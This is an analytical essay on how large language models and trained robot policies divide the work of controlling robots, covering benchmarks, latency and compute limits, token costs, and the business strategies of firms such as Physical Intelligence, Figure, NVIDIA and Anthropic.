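The programming results also suggest that comprehension was not the main obstacle. In that system, a separate segmentation model finds an object from its name and the software measures its position. Astra then stacked the blocks correctly every time in both versions, and its score on language-specified sorting was lower by three attempts out of 50. Si and colleagues also ran Astra at a higher reasoning effort and with a different prompt, so better tools may not account for all of the improvement. The *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) adds that Si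 and colleagues do not report whether trials on the test tasks helped them develop their tools. Even so, the most likely explanation for the drop under direct control is that Astra understood what to do but had trouble doing it exactly.

Trained policies did much worse. In September, the best of them succeeded in 2.7% of attempts at language-specified stacking and 0.7% at language-specified sorting. The policies had trained on the plain versions of these tasks but had seen no demonstrations of the language versions, and the language version of sorting uses unfamiliar categories of object. Their failures therefore reflect unfamiliar objects and goals as well as any difficulty in understanding the request. The policies also did poorly on the plain tasks. On plain stacking, the four strongest scored between 13.7 and 26.5 out of 100, even with credit for partial progress.

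A simpler RoboDojo task, picking up one named object, comes closer to testing recognition alone. Astra succeeded in 84% of attempts when it controlled the robot directly and in 98% when it wrote programs to do so. The best of those four policies succeeded in 28%.

*RoboDojo* concluded in July that open-ended instructions were largely unsolved for trained policies. The best policy succeeded in 1.67% of attempts in that category. By 9 October, a WAM called Awomo-0.5 had reached 22.9%, but no entry on the public leaderboard did better than Astra's direct control on the two language-specified jobs above.

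### Richer labels for the same demonstrations

One remedy is to describe each demonstration in more ways. Kim, Trevithick and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, call this dense language supervision. They label each recording at three levels, which are the whole job (such as filling a fruit bowl), subtasks (such as moving the apple into the bowl) and single movements (such as reaching, gripping and lifting). At each level, they describe the action in four ways. For the apple subtask, one label lists the arm's movements, another gives the apple's start and end positions, a third is a terse command, and the fourth is a casual request, something like "pop it into the bowl".

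Labeling the same kitchen with "lift the apple" at one moment and "open the cabinet" at another makes it harder for a policy to learn from the image alone. It also gives the policy practice at linking small differences in wording to small differences in movement.

Kim and colleagues trained policies on the same demonstrations with different labels and tested them on long household jobs in two simulators. Anthropic's frontier model Fable 5 wrote a list of instructions at the start of each job, and a smaller model used the camera images to decide when to give the policy the next instruction. The score on RoboCasa 365 counts only completed jobs, while the score on BEHAVIOR-1K, where the policies almost never completed a job, measures partial progress.

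| Labels used in training | RoboCasa 365, success | BEHAVIOR-1K, progress (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole job only, one fixed instruction | 16.9% | 0.076 |
| Subtasks | 38.1% | 0.084 |
| Subtasks in several wordings | 40.6% | 0.103 |
| Three levels of detail | 44.0% | 0.084 |
| Three levels in several wordings | 48.5% | 0.143 |

On RoboCasa 365, most of the gain came from replacing one fixed instruction with a series of subtasks. Dense labels added about ten more points. They also helped with simple movement commands. With all three levels of detail, compliance with "move the arm down" rose from 11% to 78%, and with "move the arm back" from 3% to 44%.

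When Fable 5 reworded its own instructions, the policy trained on plain subtask labels fell from 39.2% to 35.0%, while the policy trained on the full set of labels fell from 49.2% to 48.3%. This comparison used a single training run of each policy. The training data also included the test jobs, though with different kitchen layouts, so the results are better evidence about wording than about combining skills in a new order.

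Other remedies leave the labels alone. *When Vision Overrides Language* runs two versions of the policy side by side, one of which sees the instruction and one of which doesn't, and exaggerates the difference between them. In the usual form of this technique,

guided action = action without words + s × (action with words − action without words)

Suppose the scene alone makes the policy move the plate 4 centimetres right, towards the stove, and adding the instruction to use the sink on the left reduces this to 1 centimetre. With s = 1.5, the guided action is 4 + 1.5 × (1 − 4) = −0.5, so the plate moves half a centimetre left. The paper reports gains of 15.5% and 8.5% in two comparisons when a separately trained vision-only policy supplies the action predicted without the instruction. If the instruction has no effect on the policy, the difference is zero and guidance leaves the action unchanged.

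*APT* (2026) instead pretrains the action part of the network separately. It reports 77.6% on LIBERO-Plus's altered instructions, the second-best result in its comparison, and 96.1% on the original LIBERO. The 18.5-point drop suggests that the policy does use the instructions, because one that ignored them would probably have scored about the same on both.

### Corrections and questions

People rarely speak in the tidy sentences used in benchmarks. In *On Evaluating LLM Integration into Robotic Architectures*, Sarathy, Fawn and colleagues give the example "Can you… um please get mug, no, I mean class… on that table." The speaker phrases a command as a question, changes their mind halfway through, and relies on the robot to know which table they mean. The speech recogniser has also turned "glass" into "class".

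Sarathy and colleagues took 300 simple sentences and had GPT-4 rewrite them in styles that included politeness, slang, hesitation, non-native phrasing and self-correction. They then compared two ways of adding a language model to a robot that had a conventional, grammar-based parser. In one, the language model rewrote the request in simple English for the parser. In the other, it replaced the parser and produced the structured command. Replacing the parser worked better, though the researchers had expected rewriting to work at least as well. However, engineers can't inspect a language model the way they can inspect the rules of a grammar. The experiment tested whether the system understood the request, but not whether the robot carried it out.

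Correcting a robot during a task is harder, because the policy has to change what it is already doing. Kim and colleagues tested something close to this on a real arm, with a model, Astra, in place of a person, processing the camera images and sending instructions to a fine-tuned π0.5. Across stacking cups, folding a cloth, closing a lid and playing a claw-machine game, the two together succeeded in 52 of 80 attempts, compared with 41 for the policy alone. The gain includes the effects of Astra's planning and decisions to retry, so we can't credit it all to corrections. To follow a person's correction such as "no, the other one", the policy would also need to respond to small changes in wording, an ability that dense labels are meant to improve.

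Sometimes the robot should ask before it moves. A simple rule compares the cost of a question with the expected cost of a mistake. If the robot's best guess is right with probability p, it should ask when

(1 − p) × cost of a mistake > cost of asking

If a robot is asked to fetch a glass and two are equally likely to be the right one, it has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. If fetching the wrong glass wastes 30 seconds and asking a question takes 5, guessing wastes 15 seconds on average, so the robot should ask. If it has a 95% chance of being right, guessing wastes only 1.5 seconds on average, so it should fetch the glass without asking, unless a mistake could do more harm, such as breaking an heirloom. Comparing these times works only if the robot's estimate of its chance of being right is realistic, and a policy that doesn't use the instruction has no such estimate.

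The benchmarks above give robots no credit for asking questions. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, for example, Astra could only move the arms or give up. A robot that stopped to ask a sensible question would therefore fail, while one that guessed would sometimes pass. DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark better reflects what a household needs from a robot, because it includes tests of whether a model asks for help.

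### Telling, programming and showing

The main attraction of ordinary language for users is that they can set a new goal in one sentence. A person can choose among six stacking orders by naming the colours. Without language, someone would have to write a program that takes the order as a setting, or record demonstrations of each order and give the robot another way to tell them apart. A program is still better for a job that has to run identically a thousand times, because the meaning of "a bit to the right" depends on how the model interprets it.

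Exact positions are awkward to describe in words, and a grid label, a pointing finger or a tap on a screen can save much of the description. Kim and colleagues had Astra and a trained policy build a crossword together from letter cubes on a grid, with two points for each correctly placed cube or valid word. When Astra could not name cells, as in "1A", and had to use phrases such as "to the left of the B cube", the mean score over five games was 2.8 with the policy trained on ordinary labels and 5.6 with the one trained on dense labels. Both policies scored higher when Astra could name the cell.

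Movement is harder still to describe. Zhang and colleagues found that a written account of a successful attempt lowered Astra's success, with one exception among 34 tasks. In that task, which requires the robot to press buttons a certain number of times, success rose from five attempts in ten to eight. The increase could be luck, but it would make sense, because a count is much easier to put into words than the path of a wrist.

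Instructions about force have the same problem. "Press gently" doesn't specify how many newtons to use, and a person who closes a tight lid every day probably couldn't either. Kim and colleagues instead showed the frontier models this kind of skill, using short recordings of a person making small corrections at the moments when things tend to go wrong. Adding these recordings to five full demonstrations raised Astra's successes at closing a lid from two in ten attempts to five, and Fable 5's from none to two.

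## Which technical limits favour separate parts, and which favour one model?

Delay is the clearest reason to keep a large language model separate from the software that moves the joints. A pause of a few seconds does little harm while a robot works out which glass someone meant, but a robot that is tipping over must react sooner. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot in real time requires roughly 83 decisions a second. In July 2026, language models made 0.2 to 0.4 a second, even when they answered without reasoning first.

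time available per decision: 1 / 83 = 0.012 seconds

time a model needs: 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 seconds to 1 / 0.2 = 5 seconds

The models would have to be 200 to 400 times faster. To see what the gap means for a walking robot, treat the robot as a rigid pole balanced on its ankles, with its mass h metres above the floor. If it starts at rest with a small lean θ₀ and nothing corrects it, the lean after t seconds is about

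θ(t) = θ₀ × cosh(t / √(h/g))

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared and cosh is a function that soon grows exponentially. For h = 0.8, a lean of one degree is still 1.001 degrees after 12 milliseconds, but about 17 degrees after one second. The robot would be on the floor before a reply arrived at 2.5 seconds.

An arm bolted to a counter stops and holds the plate in place until the next command. Berman and colleagues therefore expect a fixed arm's performance to drop much less than a legged robot's when the simulator no longer pauses while the model computes. They already consider slow arms plausible in laboratories and light manufacturing.

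Delay causes problems even for a fixed arm when an object moves by itself. In EBench, Astra received no new images for about 1.6 seconds during a typical command. In one attempt described by Yao and colleagues, Astra placed the first of three detergent bottles within 11 commands. The second bottle fell during the next command, which lasted 3.3 seconds, and Astra spent its remaining 92 commands trying to recover that bottle and then the third.

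### Acting on old images

Action chunks let a fairly slow policy move an arm smoothly. A chunk of 50 actions, carried out at 50 a second, lasts one second. But the robot is then acting on old observations. If a prediction takes 0.1 seconds and the robot follows it for one second, the last action depends on an image that is 1.1 seconds old. If someone nudges the plate just after the camera takes the image, the gripper closes where the plate used to be.

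Developers can shorten T by discarding the end of each chunk. On EBench, π0.5 predicts 50 targets per chunk but uses only the first 30, which takes one second, before it gets new images. InternW0-Δ predicts 32 and uses the first 10, so it gets new images every third of a second but has to predict chunks three times as often.

A robot that stops to compute each chunk moves in jerks. To avoid this, the software can compute the next chunk while the current one is running. Suppose a prediction takes 0.12 seconds and the robot carries out 50 actions a second. The robot will perform six more actions before the new chunk is ready, so the software skips the first six actions of the new chunk. But if the old chunk was taking the plate around the left of the saucepan and the new one goes around the right, switching halfway could send the arm into the pan. One remedy is to give the network the actions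 that the robot will carry out in the meantime and have it plan a continuation. Computing ahead removes the pauses, but each chunk is still based on images as old as before.

Chunks can't hide a frontier model's delay in the same way. To cover a call of 2.5 to 5 seconds, the robot would have to follow a plan for at least that long without using new images.

### Slow reasoning and fast movement in one robot

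Figure's *Helix*, on the company's original 2025 system, describes a trade-off between vision-language models, which are general but slow, and robot policies, which are fast but narrow. Figure uses one of each. According to Curiosity's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*, an online profile of the model, a vision-language model with about 7 billion parameters updates the goal seven to nine times a second. A policy with 80 million parameters turns that goal into movement 200 times a second, so it acts 22 to 29 times on each update. A slightly old update usually does no harm, because a goal such as carrying the bowls to the counter stays the same for many seconds.

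In Helix 02, the policy controls the whole body at the same rate, and the balance network makes five corrections for each target the policy sets. Figure gives no rate for the slow part. Helix 2.5 followed in September 2026, but Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports no control rates for it.

In NVIDIA's GR00T line, the fast action model sometimes has to wait for a slower language model. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) announced NVIDIA's GR00T 2, a world action model (WAM), in November. A smaller version, GR00T 2 Turbo, runs on a humanoid's onboard computer and takes 124 milliseconds per prediction, according to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026). For long jobs, NVIDIA adds a language model that divides the work into steps. A robot sorting waste with this planner waited an average of more than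 seven seconds between decisions, long enough for Turbo to make over 50 predictions.

Compression helped speed up GR00T N1.7, an earlier VLA in the line. Jetson AI Lab's developer guide, *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, reports that storing many of the model's numbers in four bits, along with other optimisations, cut the time per prediction from 125 milliseconds to 39.9 without a measurable loss in task success.

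| System | Part | Updates or predictions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Original Helix | Vision-language model | 7–9 |
| Original Helix and Helix 02 | Policy | 200 |
| Helix 02 | Balance network | 1,000 |
| GR00T N1.7, compressed | VLA on the robot's computer | 25 |
| GR00T 2 Turbo | WAM on the robot's computer | 8 |
| GR00T 2 sorting waste | With a language-model planner | less than 0.15 |

The rates for Helix and GR00T aren't directly comparable. Each GR00T prediction contains a chunk of actions, while Helix's policy sends a new joint target at every update.

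### What fits on the robot

Memory limits how large a model a robot can carry and how fast it runs. NVIDIA gives its Jetson T3000 robot computer 32 gigabytes of memory, which the processor can read at 273 gigabytes a second. A conventional language model has to read nearly all its weights for every token it writes. With 7 billion weights of two bytes each, that is 14 gigabytes, so one token takes at least

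14 / 273 = 0.051 seconds

An OpenVLA-style action of seven tokens would take at least 0.36 seconds, and a 350-token chunk about 18 seconds. Four-bit weights would cut both figures to a quarter. Flow matching avoids most of this delay because it produces all the numbers in a chunk together.

For illustration, a model with a trillion parameters would need 500 gigabytes even with four-bit weights, more than 15 times the T3000's memory. Power is limited too. *NVIDIA builds open Isaac GR00T humanoid reference design for robotics research* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes NVIDIA's humanoid for university researchers, which carries its own Jetson Thor computer and a 0.972-kilowatt-hour battery that lasts about three hours. The motors and electronics together therefore use about 324 watts on average. Another 100 watts of computing would shorten the battery life to about 2.3 hours.

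The largest models therefore run in data centres, and the robot reaches them over a network. If a message takes 50 milliseconds to get there and back, a legged robot that makes a decision every 12 milliseconds has to make four before a reply arrives, even without counting the model's computing time. The connection can also fail. An arm can stop and wait, but a walking robot has to keep balancing, and a one-second chunk of actions soon runs out. Any legged robot that relies on a distant model therefore needs at least an onboard balance controller and an onboard way to stop safely.

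### Tokens and money per completed task

Direct control needs many model calls, and the calls get more expensive as an attempt goes on. In EBench, each call resends the history of the attempt. If every call adds k tokens to that history, n calls use

k × (1 + 2 + … + n) = k × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens, so twice as many calls would use about four times as many tokens. The measured increase was smaller, probably because part of each call is a fixed set of instructions. Failed attempts took 55.9 calls and 5.45 million tokens on average, compared with 27.4 calls and 1.84 million tokens for successful ones.

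Yao and colleagues counted 237 successes and 273 failures under direct control. Based on their averages, Astra used about 8 million tokens per completed task, and more than three-quarters of those tokens were used in failed attempts. On long tasks it used 20.6 million tokens per success, about nine times as many as on short ones. When Astra could call a trained policy, the number of tokens per success fell by more than half. One call to the policy can cover much more movement than one of Astra's own commands, and fewer attempts fail.

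Si and colleagues reduced the overhead by changing how Astra calls skills. They compared two systems with the same skills, including VLAs. In one, Astra called one skill at a time and received the result and camera images after each. In the other, it wrote short programs that combined several skills, checked the results and retried skills if needed. These programs returned only the images and readings that Astra requested. In one attempt, a single program replaced four model calls and returned five lines of text and no image.

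| | One skill per call | Short programs |
|---|---|---|
| Success in 700 simulated attempts | 63.1% | 71.7% |
| Model calls per attempt | 17.0 | 8.7 |
| Input tokens per attempt | 788,000 | 276,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $1.63 | $0.74 |

The 14% higher success rate in the paper's title is a relative gain, equal to 8.6 percentage points. The last three rows cover only the attempts in which both systems succeeded, so they leave out the cost of failures. Tokens fell by 65% but cost by only 55%, partly because providers charge less for text that the model has already processed. Programs used 4.5 times fewer tokens on LIBERO-PRO but only 1.5 times fewer on simple kitchen tasks. At the average cost per job, a robot doing 50 jobs a day would need $37 of model calls daily instead of about $82.

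### What gets lost between parts

Large models are slow and expensive to run, which favours separate parts, with a small, fast policy controlling the robot and a large model intervening only occasionally. The main technical argument for merging them is that separate parts have to exchange messages, which omit some information.

To test how much a description in words leaves out, Berman and colleagues replaced models' camera images with text descriptions written by Gemini 3.1, the best of their models at answering questions about images. Older Claude models did better with the text, because they had trouble judging positions from the images. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, and Gemini 3.1's own performance fell further. Replacing images with text therefore hurts performance more as models get better at reading images.

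But separate parts can exchange more than words. In NVIDIA's tests, a separate reasoning model could mark two points on the camera image, where to grip an object and where to put it. *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026), a Russian news report, says these marks raised success at short carrying tasks from 40% to 92% on one robot and from 30% to 70% on another.

With separate parts, an error in one can also go uncorrected even when another has evidence of it. Suppose a detector estimates that a plate is three centimetres to the left of its true position. The planner sends the gripper there, and it misses the plate. The gripper's sensor registers the failed grasp, but unless an engineer has built a way to send that information back to the detector, the next attempt may use the same wrong position. A single network that receives both the images and the gripper readings can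 learn to connect them.

Figure makes a similar argument about walking and handling objects. A conventional humanoid stops and steadies itself before one controller hands over to another, and Figure calls these handoffs slow and brittle. Helix 02's policy sets targets for the legs and fingers together. In Figure's main demonstration, it carried out 61 actions in a four-minute dishwasher task. The Decoder notes that the dishes were plastic and that it is unclear how the robot would manage in a different kitchen.

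### Training the whole system on its result

Parts trained separately each learn to do their own job well, which may not be what the robot needs. A detector usually gets the same penalty for a one-centimetre error in any direction. When a gripper is about to pinch the rim of a plate, an error across the rim can ruin the grasp, while an error along it hardly matters. Training the detector on whether the grasp succeeds would teach it which errors matter.

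To do this by ordinary training, the error has to pass back through the boundary between the parts. Let w be a weight in the planner, z the message it sends, a the resulting action and L the error of that action. By the chain rule,

dL/dw = dL/da × da/dz × dz/dw

If z is a list of numbers, like the messages inside Helix, all three factors can exist, and training can adjust the planner to send messages that lead to better actions. If z is a word or the name of a skill, it can't change by a tiny amount, so the derivative da/dz does not exist.

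Separate parts can still learn from the final result by trial and error. Si and colleagues trained a planner with 4 billion parameters to write robot programs, rewarding it only for completing the task. The training used just 45 task instances and left the robot's skills unchanged. On unseen instances, the planner's success rate rose from 18.8% to 44.1%, higher than that of a model from the same family with nearly seven times as many parameters but without this training. However, a failed attempt shows that something was wrong but not which part of the program to change.

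Driess and colleagues' tests of knowledge insulation showed that passing errors back through the whole system can also do damage. But the action part in those tests could still use the language part's internal features, so the results are only weak evidence about systems whose parts exchange only words.

### The same tasks with and without a planner

For a clean comparison, researchers would train the same network on the same recordings, once as a whole and once as separate parts that exchange messages. EBench offers a rougher comparison, although Yao and colleagues did not train Astra and the policy as one system. Astra and the policy together did better overall than either alone, but results on individual tasks were much less consistent.

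| Task, 20 attempts each | Astra alone | InternW0-Δ alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put glasses in their case | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Take an apple from a shelf | 70 | 15 | 75 |
| Load a dishwasher | 5 | 85 | 75 |
| Set out a teacup and teapot | 85 | 45 | 55 |
| Shop task | 0 | 60 | 5 |

On the last three tasks, the better component did better alone than in combination with the other. Across all 510 attempts, the combination succeeded in 96 that Astra had failed alone, but failed in 49 that Astra had completed alone. In 30 of those 49, the robot lost or misplaced an object while the policy was in control or just after Astra took over again. The shop task left little time to recover, because InternW0-Δ needed at least 4,161 of the 5,000 permitted steps even when it succeeded alone.

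NVIDIA reports a more consistent benefit. GR00T 2 assembled three kinds of toy in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts with a reasoning model directing it, compared with 71 to 84 without one. One possible reason is that NVIDIA's planner could send the policy instructions for the next step, which Astra could not do in EBench. NVIDIA was also testing its own product on a few chosen tasks. Both experiments measure what a planner adds to a policy that already works, so they don't show whether a single network trained on the whole job would have done better.

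### Distillation: merging knowledge but not systems

A developer can also use the large model only before the robot starts work. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Kim and colleagues had Astra control a real robot arm directly, then fine-tuned π0.5 on the successful attempts and on human demonstrations. The resulting policy runs locally and moves the arm without calling Astra.

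A policy trained on 20 human demonstrations and 20 from Astra for each of four tasks succeeded in 41 of 80 attempts. A policy trained on 40 human demonstrations per task also succeeded in 41. In this comparison, replacing half of the human demonstrations with Astra's didn't reduce the total number of successes. Measuring how much Astra's demonstrations added would require a policy trained on the 20 human demonstrations alone.

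Attempts to produce a recording could take tens of minutes, and some took more than 100. The cost fell once Astra could reuse parts of its earlier successes. For stacking cups, it dropped from about $18 for the second successful recording to $7 for the third. These figures exclude failed attempts, which add most to the cost of tasks that Astra rarely completes. However, the developer pays for each recording only once, rather than paying for a robot's calls to a frontier model on every job.

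The local policy did not learn everything Astra could contribute, since the tests of corrections showed that it did better when Astra also gave it instructions during the task. Together they also took 40–60% less time per successful attempt than Astra controlling the arm by itself. Folding a cloth took 16.3 minutes on average instead of 31.4, with the same 55% success rate. The policy learned movements for four tasks from the recordings, but a fifth task would need new recordings or Astra's help while the robot works.

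## Which commercial incentives favour merging or separation?

Robot companies choose whether to put language and action in one network, and whether to make both the robot and the model that runs it. Those that merge in one of these ways don't always merge in the other. Physical Intelligence puts language and action in a single network and supplies it for other companies' robots. Figure makes both the robot and its models but runs separate networks at different speeds.

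### Reusing what someone has already paid for

The main economic argument for building on a language model is that its training on text and images is already paid for. Developers trained these models for chatbots and coding tools, and a robot company can use them for the price of access, or for nothing if the weights are public. Physical Intelligence points out that language models are trained on a large share of the documents on the web, but no comparable store of robot data exists. Teaching a robot a new skill has therefore required many recordings made with that particular robot for that job.

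Robbyant, a robotics company within China's Ant Group, trained its open VLA on 60,000 hours of recordings, 50,000 of them from real robots, according to The News International's *Robbyant unveils LingBot-VLA 2.0* (2026). If one robot can record for 2,000 hours a year, 25 robots would need a year to record 50,000 hours. As a rough guide to wages, Taylor's *Figure AI offers up to $45 an hour to oversee humanoid robots* reports that Figure offered $40 to $45 an hour for a night-shift supervisor of robots and their operators. At $40 an hour, 50,000 hours would cost $2 million in wages, not counting the robots, repairs and discarded recordings.

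Two million dollars is not much for companies that raise hundreds of millions, so wages alone don't explain the shortage. Varied data is harder to buy, and all the data for Google's RT-1, for instance, came from one office kitchen. To get more variety, Figure is now paying people to film themselves doing chores, and it plans to spend a billion dollars on this in a year (Koetsier, 2026, *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore*).

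Each design reuses the earlier investment in a different way.

| Design | What it reuses | What the robot developer still pays for | How it benefits from a better language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate planner | A whole language model | Robot skills, model calls | Switch models and retest |
| VLA | The weights of one vision-language model | Demonstrations, further training | Repeat the robot training on the new model |
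| WAM | Usually a video-generation model | Demonstrations, further training | Only through an added planner |
| Direct control | A whole frontier model | The harness, and a call for almost every movement | Switch models and retest |

A VLA is built on a particular version of a language model, so a developer who wants a newer model's knowledge has to repeat the robot training. SayCan, which uses a separate planner, produced better plans on the same robot when just its language model was replaced. Fast progress in language models therefore favours separation, at least for the parts of the job that depend on language.

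Steady, repetitive work favours a trained policy. When Physical Intelligence released π0's weights, it said that 1 to 20 hours of a user's own data had been enough to adapt the model to a variety of tasks. At $45 an hour, 20 hours of recording costs $900 in wages. Si and colleagues' cheaper system used $0.74 of model calls per successful simulated job, so $900 would pay for about 1,200 such jobs, or 24 days of work at 50 jobs a day. Training and testing the policy would add to its cost. The savings would soon cover that cost for a robot that packs boxes all year, but might never do so for one that gets a different request every hour.

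### Frontier developers: selling access from the cloud

A frontier developer earns money when people call its model, so it gains from every machine that can call it. In August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a shared way for AI agents to operate physical devices. Fortune (2026) called it Anthropic's first foray into physical AI, although the company had already published robotics research.

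The standard consists mainly of a driver, software that gives every device the same simple commands, such as "read" to get a temperature or "write" to set one. Users add notes in ordinary language about things the code doesn't show, like the weight of a robot arm. The driver turns these notes into a reference file listing what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. The agent can write a script that runs on its own when work is too fast or too long for step-by-step reasoning. In one test, Claude learned to align a laser by adjusting it and watching the beam through a camera, then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command.

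Anthropic's stated reason for the standard is that it cuts the time needed to connect laboratory or factory equipment from the usual weeks or months to hours or minutes. The standard works with any company's model, and Anthropic plans to make it open source. A likely commercial motive is that easier connections increase demand for the models that use them, including Claude, even if competitors benefit too.

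Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, plans to support the standard, and Doosan Robotics is testing it on its own arms. Most early results, however, come from laboratories. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran one type of experiment about three times faster with an agent coordinating an arm, instruments and cameras. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to guide Claude to the cause of errors, which was foam in the samples rather than a software bug.

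Google has a stake in both designs because it develops frontier models as well as VLAs. Its DeepMind division supplies models for other companies' robots, as in the demonstration with Boston Dynamics' Spot and the trial at Mercedes-Benz. OpenAI also has a stake in both designs. Sacra, an investment research firm, lists OpenAI among the investors in Physical Intelligence, and *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI is hiring for robotics.

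### Robot-model firms: one model for many bodies

Physical Intelligence, Skild AI and Generalist each want to sell one model, or versions of it, to many robot makers and operators. On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence and Generalist opened waiting lists for access to their best models through an API, which lets other companies' software call the models. Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* notes that Google had kept a similar list for more than a year.

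Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service in which customers upload recordings, start fine-tuning on computers that Physical Intelligence manages, and then call the finished model over the network. The company had already released π0 and π0.5, but adapting them required computing power, data pipelines and people who could run both. In its launch post, which Dina quotes, the company gave another reason for leaving applications to others: construction, surgery and warehouse automation "each requires an entire company".

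The firm also stands to gain data. In an earlier post, Physical Intelligence (2026) published reports from two partners, Weave, whose robots fold laundry, and Ultra, whose robots pack online orders. Including Weave's recordings in the model's main training, rather than only in the final fine-tuning, cut missed grasps by 42% and halved how often a person had to step in. Ultra's robots packed faster when the main training included Ultra's data. These results show only that each partner's data helped that partner. If recordings from one customer also help others, a firm with many customers could improve its model faster than any of them could alone.

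Generalist trains almost all of its network from scratch, so it can't save much on pretraining by reusing a language model and has to spread the cost of its robot data over many customers instead. *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence* (Dotson, 2026) reported the company's June funding round.

It is hard to build one API for all robots because their bodies and jobs vary so much. Text has the same format for every user of a language model, but one robot may have two fingers and a wrist camera while another has ten fingers and legs. Understanding Robots gives this as one reason many companies sell hardware and software together.

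### Makers of both body and model

In February 2025, Figure ended its partnership with OpenAI. The Decoder's *Robotics startup Figure AI drops OpenAI partnership* (2025) quotes founder Brett Adcock as saying that language models were "getting smarter yet more commoditized" and had become "the smallest piece of the puzzle". He said that designing models for high-rate robot control was harder. Because Figure built its own models, he considered outside partnerships cumbersome and irrelevant to its success.

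The first half of this argument doesn't favour building everything in-house. If several suppliers sell a good language model cheaply, a robot maker has good reason to buy one and switch when a better one appears. Figure's decision makes more sense for fast control, where there was much less to buy. Adcock's remark that language models are the smallest piece of the puzzle now looks only partly right. By the autumn of 2026, frontier models could run a fixed arm through many tasks, so they mattered more than he suggested, but they were still far too slow to balance a humanoid.

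A company that builds its own robots can choose what its model is able to sense. According to Genbeta's *Brett Adcock, CEO de Figure AI y joven gurú de la IA*, the Figure 03 humanoid has cameras in its palms and touch sensors in its fingers. When the robot reaches into a cupboard for a cup and a shelf blocks the view from its head, the palm camera can still show the cup. Figure can train its model to rely on that view, while a firm that supplies models to many robot makers can't assume that every hand has a camera.

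A company that controls hardware, software and deployment can keep more of the profit if its product succeeds, according to Understanding Robots. The article names Tesla as an example, but Tesla made its money from cars, so its success is weak evidence about its Optimus humanoid. Integration also disadvantages other hardware makers, which can't use Figure's software and have to develop or find their own.

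### Chips and open models

NVIDIA sells both the onboard computers for robots and the chips that developers use to train and run large models, so it can profit from either merged or separate designs. It therefore has a reason to give other companies models and tools for building robots. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that in March NVIDIA announced robotics models and software for training and testing robots before deployment. Its partners include makers of industrial robots and humanoids. NVIDIA presents its open humanoid design as a research tool, which is plausible, but a laboratory that adopts the design also adopts NVIDIA's onboard computer.

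Open-weight developers in China give away their models. Robbyant, for example, released LingBot-VLA 2.0 in July 2026. The News International says such a model is needed because the main obstacle to using robots in industry is the lack of a unified intelligence for them. Robbyant is also working with other companies on shared data standards. If many robots use its model and record data in a compatible format, Robbyant may find it easier to improve later versions and build the robotic companions it wants to make.

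Open models also limit what others can charge. A company with its own engineers can fine-tune LingBot-VLA 2.0 or π0.5 without paying for access, so Physical Intelligence has to offer something better than its own earlier releases. Unitree's hardware business suggests that selling a cheap, widely available part can be profitable. Its inexpensive G1 humanoid, on sale since 2024, became a common machine for software research, and the demand raised Unitree's profits. According to Construction Physics, the company raised roughly $900 million in its stock-market flotation.

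### Could cloud models spread faster?

*Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) compares robots to the calculators, search engines and computers that language models already use as tools. Most robot intelligence today runs on the robot, and engineers spend time adapting it to each type of body. A frontier model in the cloud doesn't need this adaptation. A manufacturer would only have to let the model read a robot's sensors and send it commands, which a software update could make possible. Each improvement to the model would then reach every connected robot at once.

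Isola's argument is about how quickly this could bring some intelligence to a large number of machines. He does not claim that it would make any single robot better than a specialised one, and he says that robots controlled by language models are still far less capable than dedicated systems.

Market Business News cites an industry count of five million industrial robots at work in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. If only newly bought robots were more intelligent, factories would need about eight years at that rate to install as many as are already in use. A software update could in principle reach the existing robots in months.

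Many of them would need more than an update. A welding arm that repeats one path all day may have no camera, so a frontier model would have no images to work from. Anthropic's standard doesn't yet work with devices that lack a programming interface. The factory also has to check that the new arrangement is safe and works, and a faster connection doesn't shorten that work much. *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here* (Tutova, 2026) reports that Skild's co-founder Abhinav Gupta expects the breakthrough to come more gradually, one deployment at a time. Gupta sells robot models, so he benefits if deployments are hard enough to require a specialist.

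Isola himself cautions that models are slow and that internet connections add delay. He adds that control from the cloud may be less reliable than established robot systems, which matters most when a failure could hurt someone. He also warns that hackers could exploit a connection that lets a model command a robot. He suspects the delay and reliability problems can be overcome but doesn't say when.

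Each view could be right about different machines. Laboratory instruments and slow robot arms already have interfaces and can tolerate delayed replies, so cloud models could spread there quickly. A factory owner has less reason to replace a working program on a production line that loses money whenever it stops.

### What makes buyers cautious

A buyer with one job to automate cares how often the robot needs help. Ultra reports that its robots packed orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of working time, a person had to take over for about 17 minutes in eight hours. One remote operator could then look after up to 27 robots, assuming no two needed help at once. At 90% autonomy, the limit would be ten. A few percentage points can therefore determine whether the robots save any labour. A general model that does many jobs at 90% may be worth less to a warehouse than a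 narrow one that packs boxes at 96%.

A general model can do a single job as well as a specialised one. 钛媒体's *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？*, an article on a Chinese business site, says that Physical Intelligence's π0.7, released in April 2026, matched the company's earlier specialised models on several tasks. But it also lists practical demands on sellers of robot models: customers who want the model on their own computers, project-by-project pricing, rules on data, and responsibility for whether the finished system passes its acceptance test. An API covers little of this. If a robot drops a customer's goods, the robot maker, the model supplier and the installer could each blame another. Contracts can settle who pays, within the limits of the legal duties covered in a later section.

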